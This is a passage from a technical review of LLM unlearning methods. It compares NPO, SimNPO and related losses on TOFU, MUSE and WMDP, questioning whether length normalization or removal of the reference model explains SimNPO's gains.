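Fan and colleagues also say SimNPO fixes the flat early weights that make NPO resemble gradient ascent. On TOFU, SimNPO's smoothing factor starts just as flat as NPO's weight. At β = 2.5, it stays above 0.9 until the average token probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.92. For a 50-token answer, NPO's weight at β = 0.1 falls to 0.9 sooner, when the average token probability is about 0.95. NPO's weight gets there later than SimNPO's only for answers shorter than about 29 tokens. Fan and colleagues did find that NPO lost more utility than SimNPO in the early epochs, but the smoothing factor is unlikely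 to be the reason.

### What a fixed level cannot know

Neither a constant reference nor the original model accounts for how well the retrained model can guess each answer. The three invented answers from the previous section show the consequences, with β = 2.5 for SimNPO and 0.1 for NPO. The SimNPO columns give the smoothing factor before division by length.

| Answer | Tokens | Average token probability, original → retrained | SimNPO at the start | SimNPO at the retrained level | NPO at the retrained level |
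|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An author born in Paris writes in French | 10 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| A list of an author's invented book titles | 80 | 0.90 → 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| An author's date of birth | 10 | 0.60 → 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

An ideal weight would reach zero at the retrained level and not much before it. SimNPO comes closer to this than NPO on the date of birth, where its weight is nearly zero while NPO's is still at half strength. It also keeps more of its weight than NPO on the book titles. It does little better than NPO on the answer about French, which is easy to guess and should hardly change. SimNPO still lowers that answer's probability at almost three quarters of full strength, because 0.80 is a high probability whether or not the model learned the fact from the forget set.

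A fixed level also does nothing to keep the model near its original state. In preference training, *SimPO* found that the model stayed close to the reference model anyway, and attributed this to a small learning rate, training data from many domains, and the robustness of large models. A forget set about ten invented authors lacks that variety, which may help explain the drift that *Unlearning That Lasts* found under SimNPO.

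### How many steps forgetting takes

Fan and colleagues also compare the speed of the two methods mathematically. They conclude that NPO unlearns long responses faster than short ones, so it cannot unlearn both equally at the same time, while SimNPO takes about the same number of steps whatever the response's length.

Their derivation follows a single quantity, *u* = log *q*, which starts at 0 when the model is certain of the response. They set the reference to 1, assume that *u* responds to training at a steady rate, and simplify the weight by dropping its denominator. NPO's gradient is a sum over tokens, so it moves *u* with a factor of |*y*|, which SimNPO's 1/|*y*| cancels:

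$$\text{NPO: }\frac{du}{dt}=-2|y|\,e^{\beta|y|u}\qquad\qquad\text{SimNPO: }\frac{du}{dt}=-2\,e^{\beta u}$$

For NPO, the solution is $u(t)=-\frac{1}{\beta|y|}\log(1+2\beta|y|^2t)$. Setting *u* to log ε gives the time at which the average token probability has fallen to ε, and the same steps work for SimNPO:

$$t_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{(1/\varepsilon)^{\beta|y|}-1}{2\beta|y|^2}\qquad\qquad t_{\text{SimNPO}}=\frac{(1/\varepsilon)^{\beta}-1}{2\beta}$$

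The time SimNPO takes does not depend on the response length $|y|$. When $\beta|y|$ is small, NPO's time is approximately $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(2|y|)$, so a response twice as long takes about half as many steps.

At β = 0.1, however, β|*y*| is small only for very short responses. With ε = 0.5, the value Fan and colleagues use, the full formula gives these times relative to a 10-token response:

| Tokens | NPO, β = 0.1 | SimNPO |
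|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 200 | 2,600 | 1 |

The time NPO takes falls as response length increases to about 23 tokens, then rises steeply, because the weight on a long response drops nearly to zero before each token has lost half its probability. By this formula, NPO would fail to finish unlearning long passages rather than short answers, the opposite of what Fan and colleagues concluded.

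The derivation shows that NPO's speed depends on length, unlike SimNPO's. This difference arises because NPO adds up log-probabilities while SimNPO averages them. The reference model cannot be the cause, because the derivation sets the reference to 1 for both methods. Restoring NPO's real reference would only change the point from which *u* is measured.

These times also assume that one response is trained alone and that gradients stay the same size, and neither condition holds in a real model. On Forget05, Fan and colleagues measured how far the unlearned model's predictions had moved from the original model's, using KL divergence. The divergence grew at a similar, roughly logarithmic rate under NPO and SimNPO, and much faster under gradient ascent, so averaging over length did not make SimNPO noticeably slower overall.

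### Choosing β and γ

SimNPO needs a larger β than NPO because it divides the answer's log-probability by its length. On TOFU, Fan and colleagues searched β values from 1.5 to 3.5 for Forget05 and from 2.5 to 5.5 for Forget10, compared with 0.05 to 0.2 for NPO on both. For a 50-token answer, a SimNPO β of 2.5 corresponds to an NPO β of 0.05, so the ranges are closer than they look.

They also varied β and γ together on Forget05. Forget quality approached zero when β was too small or γ too large. At any fixed β, a larger γ lowered utility, and γ = 0 gave the best balance between forget quality and utility at every β they tried. *SimPO* recommends a γ between 0.5 and 1.5, but in that method the margin separates two responses.

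Both failures follow from the formula for the smoothing factor. As β approaches 0, $q^\beta$ approaches 1 for any *q*, so the smoothing factor does too. As γ grows, the constant reference $e^{-\gamma/\beta}$ approaches 0 and the smoothing factor approaches 2, just as it does when $\pi_{\text{ref}}=0$. In both limits, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each example's gradient divided by its length.

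The result for γ also bears on the diagnosis of reference-model bias, because it suggests that SimNPO benefits from reducing its weights early rather than from having a more accurate target. At β = 2.5, raising γ from 0 to 2 lowers the constant from 1 to 0.45, closer to the retrained model's average of 0.15 on Forget05. This should have helped if NPO's main fault were measuring progress from the wrong level, but it made the results worse. The test is not clean, because a single constant cannot fit every answer.

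The settings behind the released models vary much more than the TOFU ranges. OPTML-Group, which publishes Fan and colleagues' code and models, gives β = 4.5 and γ = 0 for Forget10 in *SimNPO-Unlearned Model on Task "TOFU"*. For a hazardous-knowledge model, its *SimNPO WMDP llama3 8b* appears to list β = 0.1 and γ = 0. The MUSE settings are second-hand, from the hosting service Featherless, which gives β = 0.7 for both models, with γ = 3 in *SimNPO MUSE News Llama 2 7b* and γ = 0 in *SimNPO MUSE Books iclm 7b*. The γ for News is outside the range of 0 to 2 that Fan and colleagues say they searched.

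If these figures are right, the weights behave very differently from task to task. The table gives the smoothing factor at average token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.15, which are the levels of the original and retrained models, respectively, on Forget05.

| Released model | β | γ | Smoothing factor at 0.99 | Smoothing factor at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU Forget10 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
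| MUSE Books | 0.7 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| MUSE News | 0.7 | 3 | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| WMDP | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

On Forget10, the weight falls nearly to zero before an answer reaches 0.15. With the News and WMDP settings, the weight hardly changes, so SimNPO is close to length-weighted gradient ascent, and limiting damage must depend mostly on the retain loss and the length of training.

### The retain weight is part of the comparison

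Fan and colleagues searched λ from 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO on TOFU and from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO. For a 50-token answer, even the lowest SimNPO setting favours the retain set more than the highest NPO setting does, because SimNPO's forget loss is also smaller. SimNPO's starting weight is about 1/50, compared with 1 for NPO, so its retain loss counts as much relative to the forget loss as it would under NPO with a λ between 2.5 and 12.5.

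This ratio is especially important with Adam-type optimizers. Fan and colleagues report using AdamW for their synthetic experiments, and it is the usual choice for fine-tuning language models. These optimizers rescale their steps, so multiplying the forget loss by 1/50 would have almost no effect if there were no other loss. With a retain loss present, the same factor shifts each step towards the retain set. If all answers were equally long, dividing the forget loss by |*y*| would be nearly the same as multiplying λ by |*y*|.

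SimNPO's smaller loss of utility in the early epochs could therefore come from this balance rather than from better weights. Ruling that out would require testing NPO with larger values of λ. Fan and colleagues' search stopped at 1.5, below the λ of 2 at which Zhang and colleagues got their best forget quality on Forget10.

There is also some doubt about which loss the 0.125 weight multiplies. OPTML-Group's Forget10 card gives λ = 0.125 and applies it to the retain loss, as the SimNPO paper does. The full name of a later model from the open-unlearning project, *unlearn tofu Llama 3.2 1B Instruct forget10 SimNPO* (2025), includes the settings "b4.5", "a1" and "g0.125", with no explanation of the letters. They could mean a weight of 1 on the retain loss and 0.125 on the forget loss. If Fan and colleagues' runs used those weights, the retain loss's weight relative to the forget loss would have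 been 64 times what the published formula implies.

The searches differed in other ways. On Forget05, Fan and colleagues trained NPO for up to 20 epochs and SimNPO for 10, both at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. On MUSE, they tuned β, γ and λ for SimNPO but kept the benchmark's own settings for NPO. On WMDP, they treated the methods more evenly, with λ fixed at 5 and the same search ranges for β and the learning rate.

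### Memory

Removing the reference model saves the memory needed for a second copy of the model, about 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, and the computation of running that copy on every forget example. *SimPO* claims the same advantage over DPO. In unlearning, though, developers can get most of this saving without changing the loss, because NPO needs only one fixed number per example from the reference model, the log-probability of the response. A developer can compute the 200 numbers for Forget05 once, store them, and unload the copy before training starts.

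## Controlled tests with split forget sets and synthetic data

The formulas predict how NPO and SimNPO weight different examples, but not how much those weights matter in a trained model. To find out, Fan and colleagues ran experiments where they decided beforehand which forget examples should be easy and which hard. They split TOFU's Forget05 set by answer length and, separately, by how well the model had memorized the answers. They also trained a very small model on synthetic sequences.

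### Short and long answers

After unlearning Forget05 with NPO, Fan and colleagues scored the 100 shorter answers and the 100 longer ones separately. Forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. They conclude that NPO does worse on short answers, which they regard as hard.

The gaps behind the two scores are nearly the same. With 100 truth ratios in each list, a forget quality of 0.58 corresponds to a largest gap of 11 questions between the unlearned and retrained models, and 0.81 corresponds to a gap of 9. Neither gap is unusual, since the score drops below 0.05 only at a gap of 20. NPO therefore passed on both halves, and the scores cannot show that it did better on one than on the other.

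A difference of two questions may also depend on which answers GPT-4 wrote for the test. Cho, Hwang and colleagues report in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth* that forget quality is highly sensitive to which answers' probabilities it compares.

Forget quality also doesn't show the direction of an error, because forgetting too little and forgetting too much can both lower the score. Fan and colleagues assume that NPO forgets short answers too little, but NPO's weight formula suggests that it could just as well forget them too much. A better test would compare the two models question by question and check whether the signed error changes with answer length.

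### Answers the model had learned and answers it had not

The memorization split gives a much clearer result. Fan and colleagues divided Forget05 into two halves with the same kind of content and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the retain set plus one half. The resulting model had memorized that half but had never been trained on the other. They then used NPO and SimNPO to unlearn both halves together. The table also gives the gap, in questions out of 100, that corresponds to each score.

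| Model | Forget quality, trained half | Forget quality, held-out half | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 (25 or more) | 0.01 (23 or 24) | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.00 (25 or more) | 0.47 (12) | 0.49 |
| SimNPO | 0.70 (10) | 0.70 (10) | 0.57 |

NPO failed on the trained half by far more than chance would explain, while SimNPO came close to the retrained model on both halves and kept more utility than NPO.

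Gradient size better explains how the problem begins than the cause Fan and colleagues give, which is the reference model's high probability for the trained half. That probability cannot start the problem, because all of NPO's weights start at 1. Suppose that trained answers start with an average token probability of 0.99, and held-out answers with 0.15, the retrained model's average on Forget05. If the tokens within each answer are equally probable, the gradient for a held-out token is roughly 85 times as large as for a trained one. NPO's equal starting weights leave that ratio unchanged. SimNPO's smoothing factor at β = 2.5 is 0.99 for the trained answers and 0.017 for the held-out ones, which reduces the ratio to about 1.5.

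NPO's weights shift effort back to the trained half, but late. For 50-token answers at β = 0.1, the per-token probability of the held-out answers would have to fall from 0.15 to about 0.05 before NPO put equal effort into a trained answer whose probability had not yet changed. By then, NPO would have pushed the held-out answers a full nat per token below where they should have stayed, which may account for some of the lost utility.

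The standard TOFU task cannot reveal this problem because nearly all its forget answers start at about the same probability. Length is also unlikely to explain the result, since the two halves should contain answers of similar length. The result is therefore the best evidence in the SimNPO paper that using a fixed level can allocate effort better than using the reference model.

NPO scored 0.79 on the standard Forget05 task, where it had to unlearn 200 memorized answers, so its complete failure with 100 is surprising. The held-out answers may have caused the failure, but so may settings that suited the standard task and not this one. Fan and colleagues don't report β, the retain weight, the number of epochs or the spread across runs for this experiment.

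An answer the model never saw is also a debatable choice of easy example. The paper defines an easy example as one that starts close to the boundary set by the retrained model. An unseen answer starts on that boundary, so a method can do no better than leave it alone. People who ask for their data to be deleted usually mean data the model trained on, and few real forget sets would be half unseen text. Such a mix is more realistic for a developer who collects documents on a dangerous subject without knowing which ones the model has learned.

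The starting score on the held-out half is also strange. Neither the starting model nor the retrained model had trained on that half, so they should behave alike on it, but they differed by 23 or 24 questions in 100. By comparison, Maini and colleagues found a gap of about 12 in 200 between two models that had trained on different amounts of the data.

One possible cause is leakage between the halves. Fan and colleagues do not say whether they divided Forget05 by author or by question. If they divided it by question, training on one half would have taught the model much about the authors in the held-out half. The held-out answers would then be weakly memorized rather than unseen, which would make them fairer as easy examples. Another possible cause is that the starting and retrained models came from fine-tuning runs with different settings. In that case, some of the gap in every row of the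 table would come from those settings rather than from forgetting.

### Chains of ten states

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. Fan and colleagues used chains with ten states. The retain chains move mostly among states 1 to 3, one set of forget chains (Forget1) among states 4 to 6, and another (Forget2) among states 7 to 9. From any of its own three states, a chain moves to one of those three 80% of the time and otherwise to one of the other seven. From any of those seven, it moves to any of the ten states with equal probability.

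The synthetic dataset had 10,000 retain chains and 5,000 of each forget type, and 80% of them were used to train a four-layer GPT-2 language model. Unlearning then ran for 50 steps with four sequences per step, apparently without a retain loss.

Both scores use the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the true transition probabilities. On forget chains, higher divergence is better, and Fan and colleagues call it forget quality, though it is unrelated to the TOFU *p*-value of the same name. On retain chains, lower divergence is better, and they call it retain distance. As unlearning proceeds, each method traces a curve of retain distance against forget quality. At any given forget quality, the method with the lower curve has done less damage. Comparing curves is fairer than comparing one checkpoint per method because it holds the amount of forgetting equal.

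The retrained model provides the natural point of comparison. It encounters state 7 only when a retain chain strays there, so it learns that any state may follow. (The paper's appendix describes this model as trained on the forget data only, presumably a slip for the retain data, since such a model would have forgotten nothing.)

In the first test, the retain and Forget1 chains had 20 states and the Forget2 chains had 5. At the retrained model's forget quality of 0.44 on the short chains, NPO had a higher retain distance than SimNPO. SimNPO's curves for the short and long chains were also closer together than NPO's.

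This result supports length normalization but provides little evidence about the reference model. The starting model had learned both kinds of forget chain and should predict each state in them about equally well, so the reference gives no reason to treat them differently. But under NPO, a 20-state chain contributes four times as many token gradients as a 5-state chain. By the time NPO has unlearned the short chains, it has probably lowered the probability of the long ones too far.

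The second test better isolates the effect of the reference model. All the chains had 20 states, and Fan and colleagues left Forget2 out of the initial training, so there was nothing to unlearn in that set. NPO still raised the divergence on Forget2 faster than SimNPO did, and it did worse on Forget1. The researchers think NPO damaged the model by continuing to unlearn Forget2.

The weights fit that explanation. If the starting model has learned the transition probabilities exactly, it gives an average state a probability of about 0.14 in Forget1 and 0.10 in Forget2. At the start of training with β = 4, SimNPO puts about four times as much weight on Forget1 as on Forget2, while NPO weights them equally. This is the same pattern as in the memorization split, but without TOFU's uncertainties about authors and fine-tuning runs.

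Fan and colleagues chose β separately for each method, using a grid search for the best trade-off. SimNPO used 4 in both tests, while NPO used 0.2 in the first and 1.0 in the second. When all sequences have 20 states, a SimNPO β of 4 corresponds to an NPO β of 0.2, so in the second test NPO differed from SimNPO in temperature as well as in its use of a reference model. At β = 1.0, NPO's weight on a chain drops to one half once the chain has lost 1.1 nats of log-probability in total, compared with 5.5 nats at β = 0.2. Separate tuning is fair to both methods, but it makes the cause of the difference in results harder to identify. Including NPO's curve at β = 0.2 in the second test would have helped to isolate the effect of the reference model.

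If the experiment used no retain loss, SimNPO's advantage cannot have come from a more favourable retain weight, as it could have in the TOFU comparisons.

Unlike TOFU, the artificial chains give the model no text to memorize, because no next state has a probability above about 0.27. The model learns only a pattern, which the test measures on new chains. The tiny gradients of memorized tokens, which slow unlearning so much on TOFU, therefore never arise. The scoring also differs from TOFU's, because the score on forget chains keeps rising past the retrained model's level. Over-forgetting therefore improves the score, and any resulting harm shows up only in the retain distance.

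### Gradient weights and the early loss of utility

Fan and colleagues attribute NPO's early loss of utility in the standard Forget05 runs to its flat gradient weights, but the learning-rate schedule complicates this explanation. In all the experiments, the learning rate rose steadily during the first epoch and declined afterwards. NPO's weights stay near 1 while the model has hardly moved, and a low learning rate keeps it from moving. NPO therefore most resembles gradient ascent in an epoch when the learning rate averages only about half its peak, which should limit the damage but does not rule it out. The lost utility did not bring a closer match to the retrained model, since NPO's forget quality was below SimNPO's throughout.

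### Relearning

A model that seems to have forgotten something may recover it after a little further training. Fan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the unlearned models for three epochs on a fifth of Forget05, or 40 questions. They used either the questions with the shortest answers or a random selection, and repeated the random version five times. SimNPO started with a higher forget quality than NPO and lost it more slowly. NPO lost more after relearning the shortest answers than after relearning random ones, while SimNPO was robust to both.

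SimNPO's slower decline may partly be an effect of the forget-quality scale. On 200 questions, widening the gap from 9 questions to 13 lowers forget quality from 0.99 to 0.79, but widening it from 13 to 17 lowers it to 0.47. If relearning widened both models' gaps by four questions, NPO's score would still fall faster because it starts lower.

The difference between short and random answers under NPO is harder to explain away, since both versions start from the same unlearned model. The shortest answers did more harm even though they give the model fewer tokens to relearn from, which suggests that NPO leaves short answers easier to recover. This is better evidence for the paper's claim about length than the two scores from the length split.

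### Uneven forgetting in independent work

Shao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *BalDRO*, followed individual forget examples under NPO and also found that they were forgotten at very different rates. They measured forgetting by perplexity, the reciprocal of the average token probability. Examples that started with similar perplexities had very different ones after the same number of training epochs.

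These measurements support the claim that NPO forgets unevenly, but they do not support reference-model bias as the cause. If two examples start with similar perplexities, the reference model gives their tokens similar average probabilities, so it is unlikely to explain why one is forgotten more than the other. Differences in length may contribute, as may overlap with other forget examples or with what the model keeps learning from the retain set. Shao and colleagues also cite Krishnan and others, who found that a fact's frequency in the pretraining data strongly affects how hard it is to forget. TOFU cannot test this effect because the authors it describes are invented.

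Shao and colleagues do not think SimNPO solves the problem either. They argue that NPO, SimNPO and SatImp, a method that weights each token by its current probability, all use formulas chosen in advance. They say these formulas cannot adapt as the difficulty of examples changes, so easy examples are over-forgotten while hard ones remain under-forgotten.

BalDRO instead gives extra weight to the examples with the highest current forget loss. The idea comes from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst case among many possible mixtures of the data. One version, BalDRO-G, trains only on the half of each batch with the highest losses. The other, BalDRO-DV, keeps every example but weights it in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is its forget loss and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly high losses count.

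Both versions can use NPO's loss, including its reference model. Shao and colleagues report that on TOFU, this raised forget quality by more than 20% over NPO alone and modestly improved utility. Because forget quality is a *p*-value, such a gain can be small. For instance, a 20% rise from 0.79 would narrow the gap by only two or three questions in 200.

Even a modest gain is relevant to the diagnosis, because BalDRO improves on NPO while still measuring progress from the original model. BalDRO's improvement may come partly from favouring short answers, as SimNPO does. At β = 0.1, if log-probability has fallen by 0.1 nats per token, NPO's loss is 12.0 for a 20-token answer and 2.5 for a 200-token one. Among answers with the same per-token fall, choosing those with the highest NPO loss therefore means choosing the shortest.

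## Whether length normalization or removing the reference does the work

A developer could make either of SimNPO's two changes to NPO without the other, so there are four possible losses. All four have the form

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\rho^{\beta}\right)$$

and differ only in ρ. Here *q* is the average token probability under the model being unlearned, and $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity under the reference model.

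| | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| With a reference | $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (NPO) | $\rho=q/q_{\text{ref}}$ (length-normalized NPO) |
| Without a reference | $\rho=\pi_\theta$ | $\rho=q$ (SimNPO) |

In every cell the smoothing factor is $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$, and averaging also divides each example's gradient by its length. The next table gives this factor at the start of unlearning for three responses, with β = 0.05 for the summed losses and 2.5 for the averaged ones, which makes the temperatures equal for a 50-token answer.

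| Loss | 50 tokens at 0.99 | 50 tokens at 0.15 | 2,048 tokens at 0.50 | Divides by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Length-normalized NPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Summed, no reference | 0.99 | 0.017 | 3 × 10⁻³¹ | No |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.017 | 0.30 | Yes |

Removing the reference makes the starting factor depend on the probability the model assigns to a response. Averaging the log-probability over tokens keeps the response's length from distorting that factor.

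The summed loss without a reference fails on long text because it treats any passage with a tiny total probability as already forgotten. At β = 0.05, a 2,048-token passage with an average token probability of 0.95 would start with a gradient factor of 0.01, even though the model could probably reproduce much of it. NPO avoids this problem because the reference model's probability is just as tiny, so the two cancel.

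A smaller β would fix the weighting of long passages but worsen it for short answers. With β = 0.0012, the passage at 0.50 would get about the same factor as under SimNPO. But a 50-token answer would then keep at least half its weight until its log-probability had fallen by about 18 nats per token, so training on it would in practice be gradient ascent.

### The comparison at β = 0

Fan and colleagues did not test length-normalized NPO, but one of their experiments partly separates the two changes. At β = 0 the reference drops out and the four losses reduce to two. The summed losses become plain gradient ascent, and the averaged losses become gradient ascent with each example's gradient divided by its length. With a retain loss added, plain gradient ascent is known as gradient difference.

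On Forget05, the length-weighted version had much better forget quality than plain gradient difference. SimNPO with its usual β did even better and came closest to the retrained model. Fan and colleagues conclude that length normalization also explains why SimNPO has better forget quality than NPO. This fits poorly with the rest of their paper, where they attribute NPO's weaknesses to the reference model.

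The experiment is good evidence that dividing by length can help, but plain gradient difference left a lot of room for improvement. Its forget quality in the main Forget05 results was 3.6 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a gap of about 63 questions in 200. Almost any change that restrained gradient ascent might have narrowed a gap that wide.

Dividing the forget loss by answer length restrains it by making short and long answers count equally and by shifting the balance towards the retain loss. That shift alone could improve forget quality, as a larger retain weight did in Zhang and colleagues' tests of NPO. Running plain gradient difference with the retain weight λ multiplied by the average answer length would show which effect matters.

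The comparison cannot test the effect of removing the reference model, because neither loss has one at β = 0. It also doesn't show how much length normalization would help NPO, whose gradient weight already shrinks as the model forgets.

The weight formulas partly settle the question for standard TOFU, because the reference model hardly affects the weights of memorized answers. Once an answer's average token probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.15, the smoothing factor at β = 2.5 is 0.0177 under length-normalized NPO and 0.0173 under SimNPO. If SimNPO beats NPO there because of its weights, length normalization must account for most of the difference.

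### The same two changes in preference training

Researchers have tested all four combinations in preference training. *SimPO* reports results for two versions of Mistral-7B. The Base version learned from an existing set of preference pairs, and the Instruct version from responses it had generated itself. The scores below are win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own.

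| Method | Reference | Averaged | Margin γ | Base (%) | Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | No | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with averaging | Yes | Yes | No | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| SimPO without averaging | No | No | Yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO without a margin | No | Yes | No | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

The loss with neither a reference nor averaging came last in both settings, so averaging matters a great deal once the reference is removed. With the reference kept, averaging raised DPO's score by 5.9 points in the Base setting but lowered it by 5.1 in the Instruct setting. The researchers attribute this difference to response length in the preference data. The Base data had a strong length bias, whereas preferred and rejected responses in the Instruct data were of similar length.

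SimNPO normally has no margin, so the closest test of its removal of the reference is to compare DPO with averaging to SimPO without a margin. Removing the reference lowered the win rate by 4.2 points in the Base setting and raised it by 9.2 in the Instruct setting. Both differences are well above the sampling error, which is a little over one point for the uncorrected win rates.

Like averaging, subtracting the reference model's log-probability reduces the effect of length, because that log-probability is a sum over the same tokens. *SimPO* measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability after training. The correlation was 0.82 with neither a reference nor averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

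Not all of this carries over to unlearning. If every token had the same reference probability, averaging over tokens would subtract the same number from both responses in a preference pair, and the reference would cancel out. SimPO therefore needs no reference level, while SimNPO replaces the reference model with a constant. Removing the reference is thus a bigger change in SimPO than in SimNPO.

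Length also causes different problems in preference training and unlearning. In preference training, a summed loss without a reference rewards the model for making long responses more probable, and *SimPO* found that the resulting model wrote long, repetitive text. An unlearning loss does not raise the probability of any forget response, and a summed loss without a reference fails there because it gives long passages almost no weight. The measures of success also differ, since preference training is scored by a judge's opinion of chat answers and unlearning by closeness to a retrained model.

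The argument about gradient size does transfer from DPO to NPO. *SimPO* points out that longer responses produce larger updates under DPO and can dominate training. They can also dominate early in training under NPO, and dividing by length has the same effect on both methods.

### Weights for single tokens

A loss can also remove length from the weight by giving every token a weight of its own. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* tested two losses of this kind. Token-wise NPO keeps the reference model but compares the two models one token at a time. Weighted gradient ascent has no reference and uses a power of the token's current probability. If $p_i$ is the probability of token *i* and $p_{\text{ref},i}$ is its probability under the reference model, the weights are

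$$w_i^{\text{token-wise NPO}}=\frac{2p_i^{\beta}}{p_i^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref},i}^{\beta}}\qquad\qquad w_i^{\text{weighted GA}}=p_i^{\alpha}$$

Each loss multiplies a token's log-probability by its weight and adds up the results, without dividing by length.

Gradient ascent tends to push hardest on what the model has already forgotten, and weighted gradient ascent reverses this. At α = 5, the value used for Forget05, the weight $p^\alpha$ is 0.95 at *p* = 0.99, 0.03 at 0.5 and less than 0.0001 at 0.15. The training code has to treat the weight as a constant at each step. Otherwise the loss $p^\alpha\log p$ would have its minimum at $p=e^{-1/\alpha}$, and unlearning would stop at a probability of 0.82.

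The researchers compared these losses with NPO, but not with SimNPO, on TOFU, using two models and all three forget sets. They ran every method for five epochs with a retain loss that keeps the model's predictions on retained data close to the original model's. One of their main measures is extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer after seeing only a small part of it. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B. Its last column converts forget quality into the largest gap from the retrained model. This conversion assumes that the paper reports forget quality as natural logarithms, which is consistent with its Forget01 values.

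| Task | Loss | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retained data | Utility | Gap (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget05 | Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 80 of 200 |
| | NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 46 of 200 |
| | Token-wise NPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 80 of 200 |
| | Weighted gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 58 of 200 |
| Forget10 | Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 | about 134 of 400 |
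| | NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.51 | about 72 of 400 |
| | Token-wise NPO | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.64 | about 75 of 400 |
| | Weighted gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.62 | about 101 of 400 |

Token-wise NPO had lower extraction strength on the forget set and higher utility than NPO in all six combinations of model and task. It keeps the reference model, so a loss can improve greatly on NPO by these measures without dropping the reference.

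Token-wise NPO came closer than NPO to the retrained model in four of the six combinations, but not in the two shown above. On Forget05, its gap of 80 questions is as wide as before unlearning, although the model could no longer produce the answers. The most likely explanation is that it overshot, moving its truth ratios past the retrained model's. The researchers say they aim to erase as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, which differs from imitating a retrained model, and they chose their settings for that goal.

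Those settings also make the comparison with NPO less direct. NPO ran at β = 0.5, above the range that Fan and colleagues searched, and its weight on a 50-token answer halves once each token has lost about 4% of its probability. Token-wise NPO ran at β = 4 on Forget05, where a token's weight halves after the token has lost 24%. Some of the difference in forgetting may come from token-wise NPO's weights falling later.

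Comparing token-wise NPO with weighted gradient ascent roughly tests the effect of the reference model separately from that of length. On TOFU, most tokens start with a probability near 1, so token-wise NPO's weight is close to $2p^\beta/(1+p^\beta)$, which has much the same shape as weighted gradient ascent's $p^\alpha$. Weighted gradient ascent had the higher utility in five of the six combinations, but each method had the lower extraction strength on the forget set in three. Neither came consistently closer to the retrained model. The researchers recommend weighted gradient ascent as the default, partly because it has only one setting to tune.

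They also found some evidence for NPO's original weight. They estimated how much unlearning each example would harm the rest of the model by taking the product of two gradients, one from the unlearning step and one from the loss on retained data. NPO tended to give larger weights to examples that did little harm, although these examples also contributed less to forgetting. The pattern was unreliable, and weights between 0.4 and 0.6 often went to harmful examples. Still, how far the model has moved from the reference on an example can be useful to know, even if it is a poor measure of how much more unlearning the example needs.

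*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* sorts token weights into two families. Saturation-based weights, such as those in weighted gradient ascent, give more weight to tokens the model has not yet forgotten. Importance-based weights give more to the tokens that matter most to the content. The paper's method, SatImp, combines the two and gives the most weight to tokens with a middling loss. A larger β₁ shifts the weights towards saturation, and a larger β₂ shifts them towards importance. A weight such as $p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}$ does this, and peaks at $p=\beta_1/(\beta_1+\beta_2)$. It uses neither a reference model nor the length of the response. But $(1-p)^{\beta_2}$ is small for tokens with probability 0.99, which already have small gradients, so a large β₂ would make memorized text even slower to unlearn.

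### Averaging with the reference kept

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, use a loss that resembles length-normalized NPO. It keeps the reference model and averages over tokens, but it compares raw scores instead of log-probabilities:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\exp\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat y|}\sum_{i}\left(z_i-z_i^{\text{ref}}\right)\right)\right)$$

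Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token *i*, and $\hat y$ contains only the words that a separate model, such as GPT-4, marked as unwanted. The ordinary training loss preserves the other words in the answer. The researchers chose raw scores because a model can lower a token's probability by raising the scores of other tokens, which may disturb knowledge the model should keep. Raw scores also help with memorized text, because a token's score has a derivative of 1 with respect to itself, whatever the token's probability, so a token at 0.99 does not start with a tiny gradient as it does under NPO.

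On Forget05, this loss kept more utility than NPO at a similar forget quality, even when NPO used the same marked words and the same preservation loss. Both losses use a reference model, so removing it cannot explain the gain. But this loss changes both the averaging and the quantity averaged, and either could explain the gain. The standard NPO baseline also looks weak, because its utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.57 in Fan and colleagues' runs on the same task.

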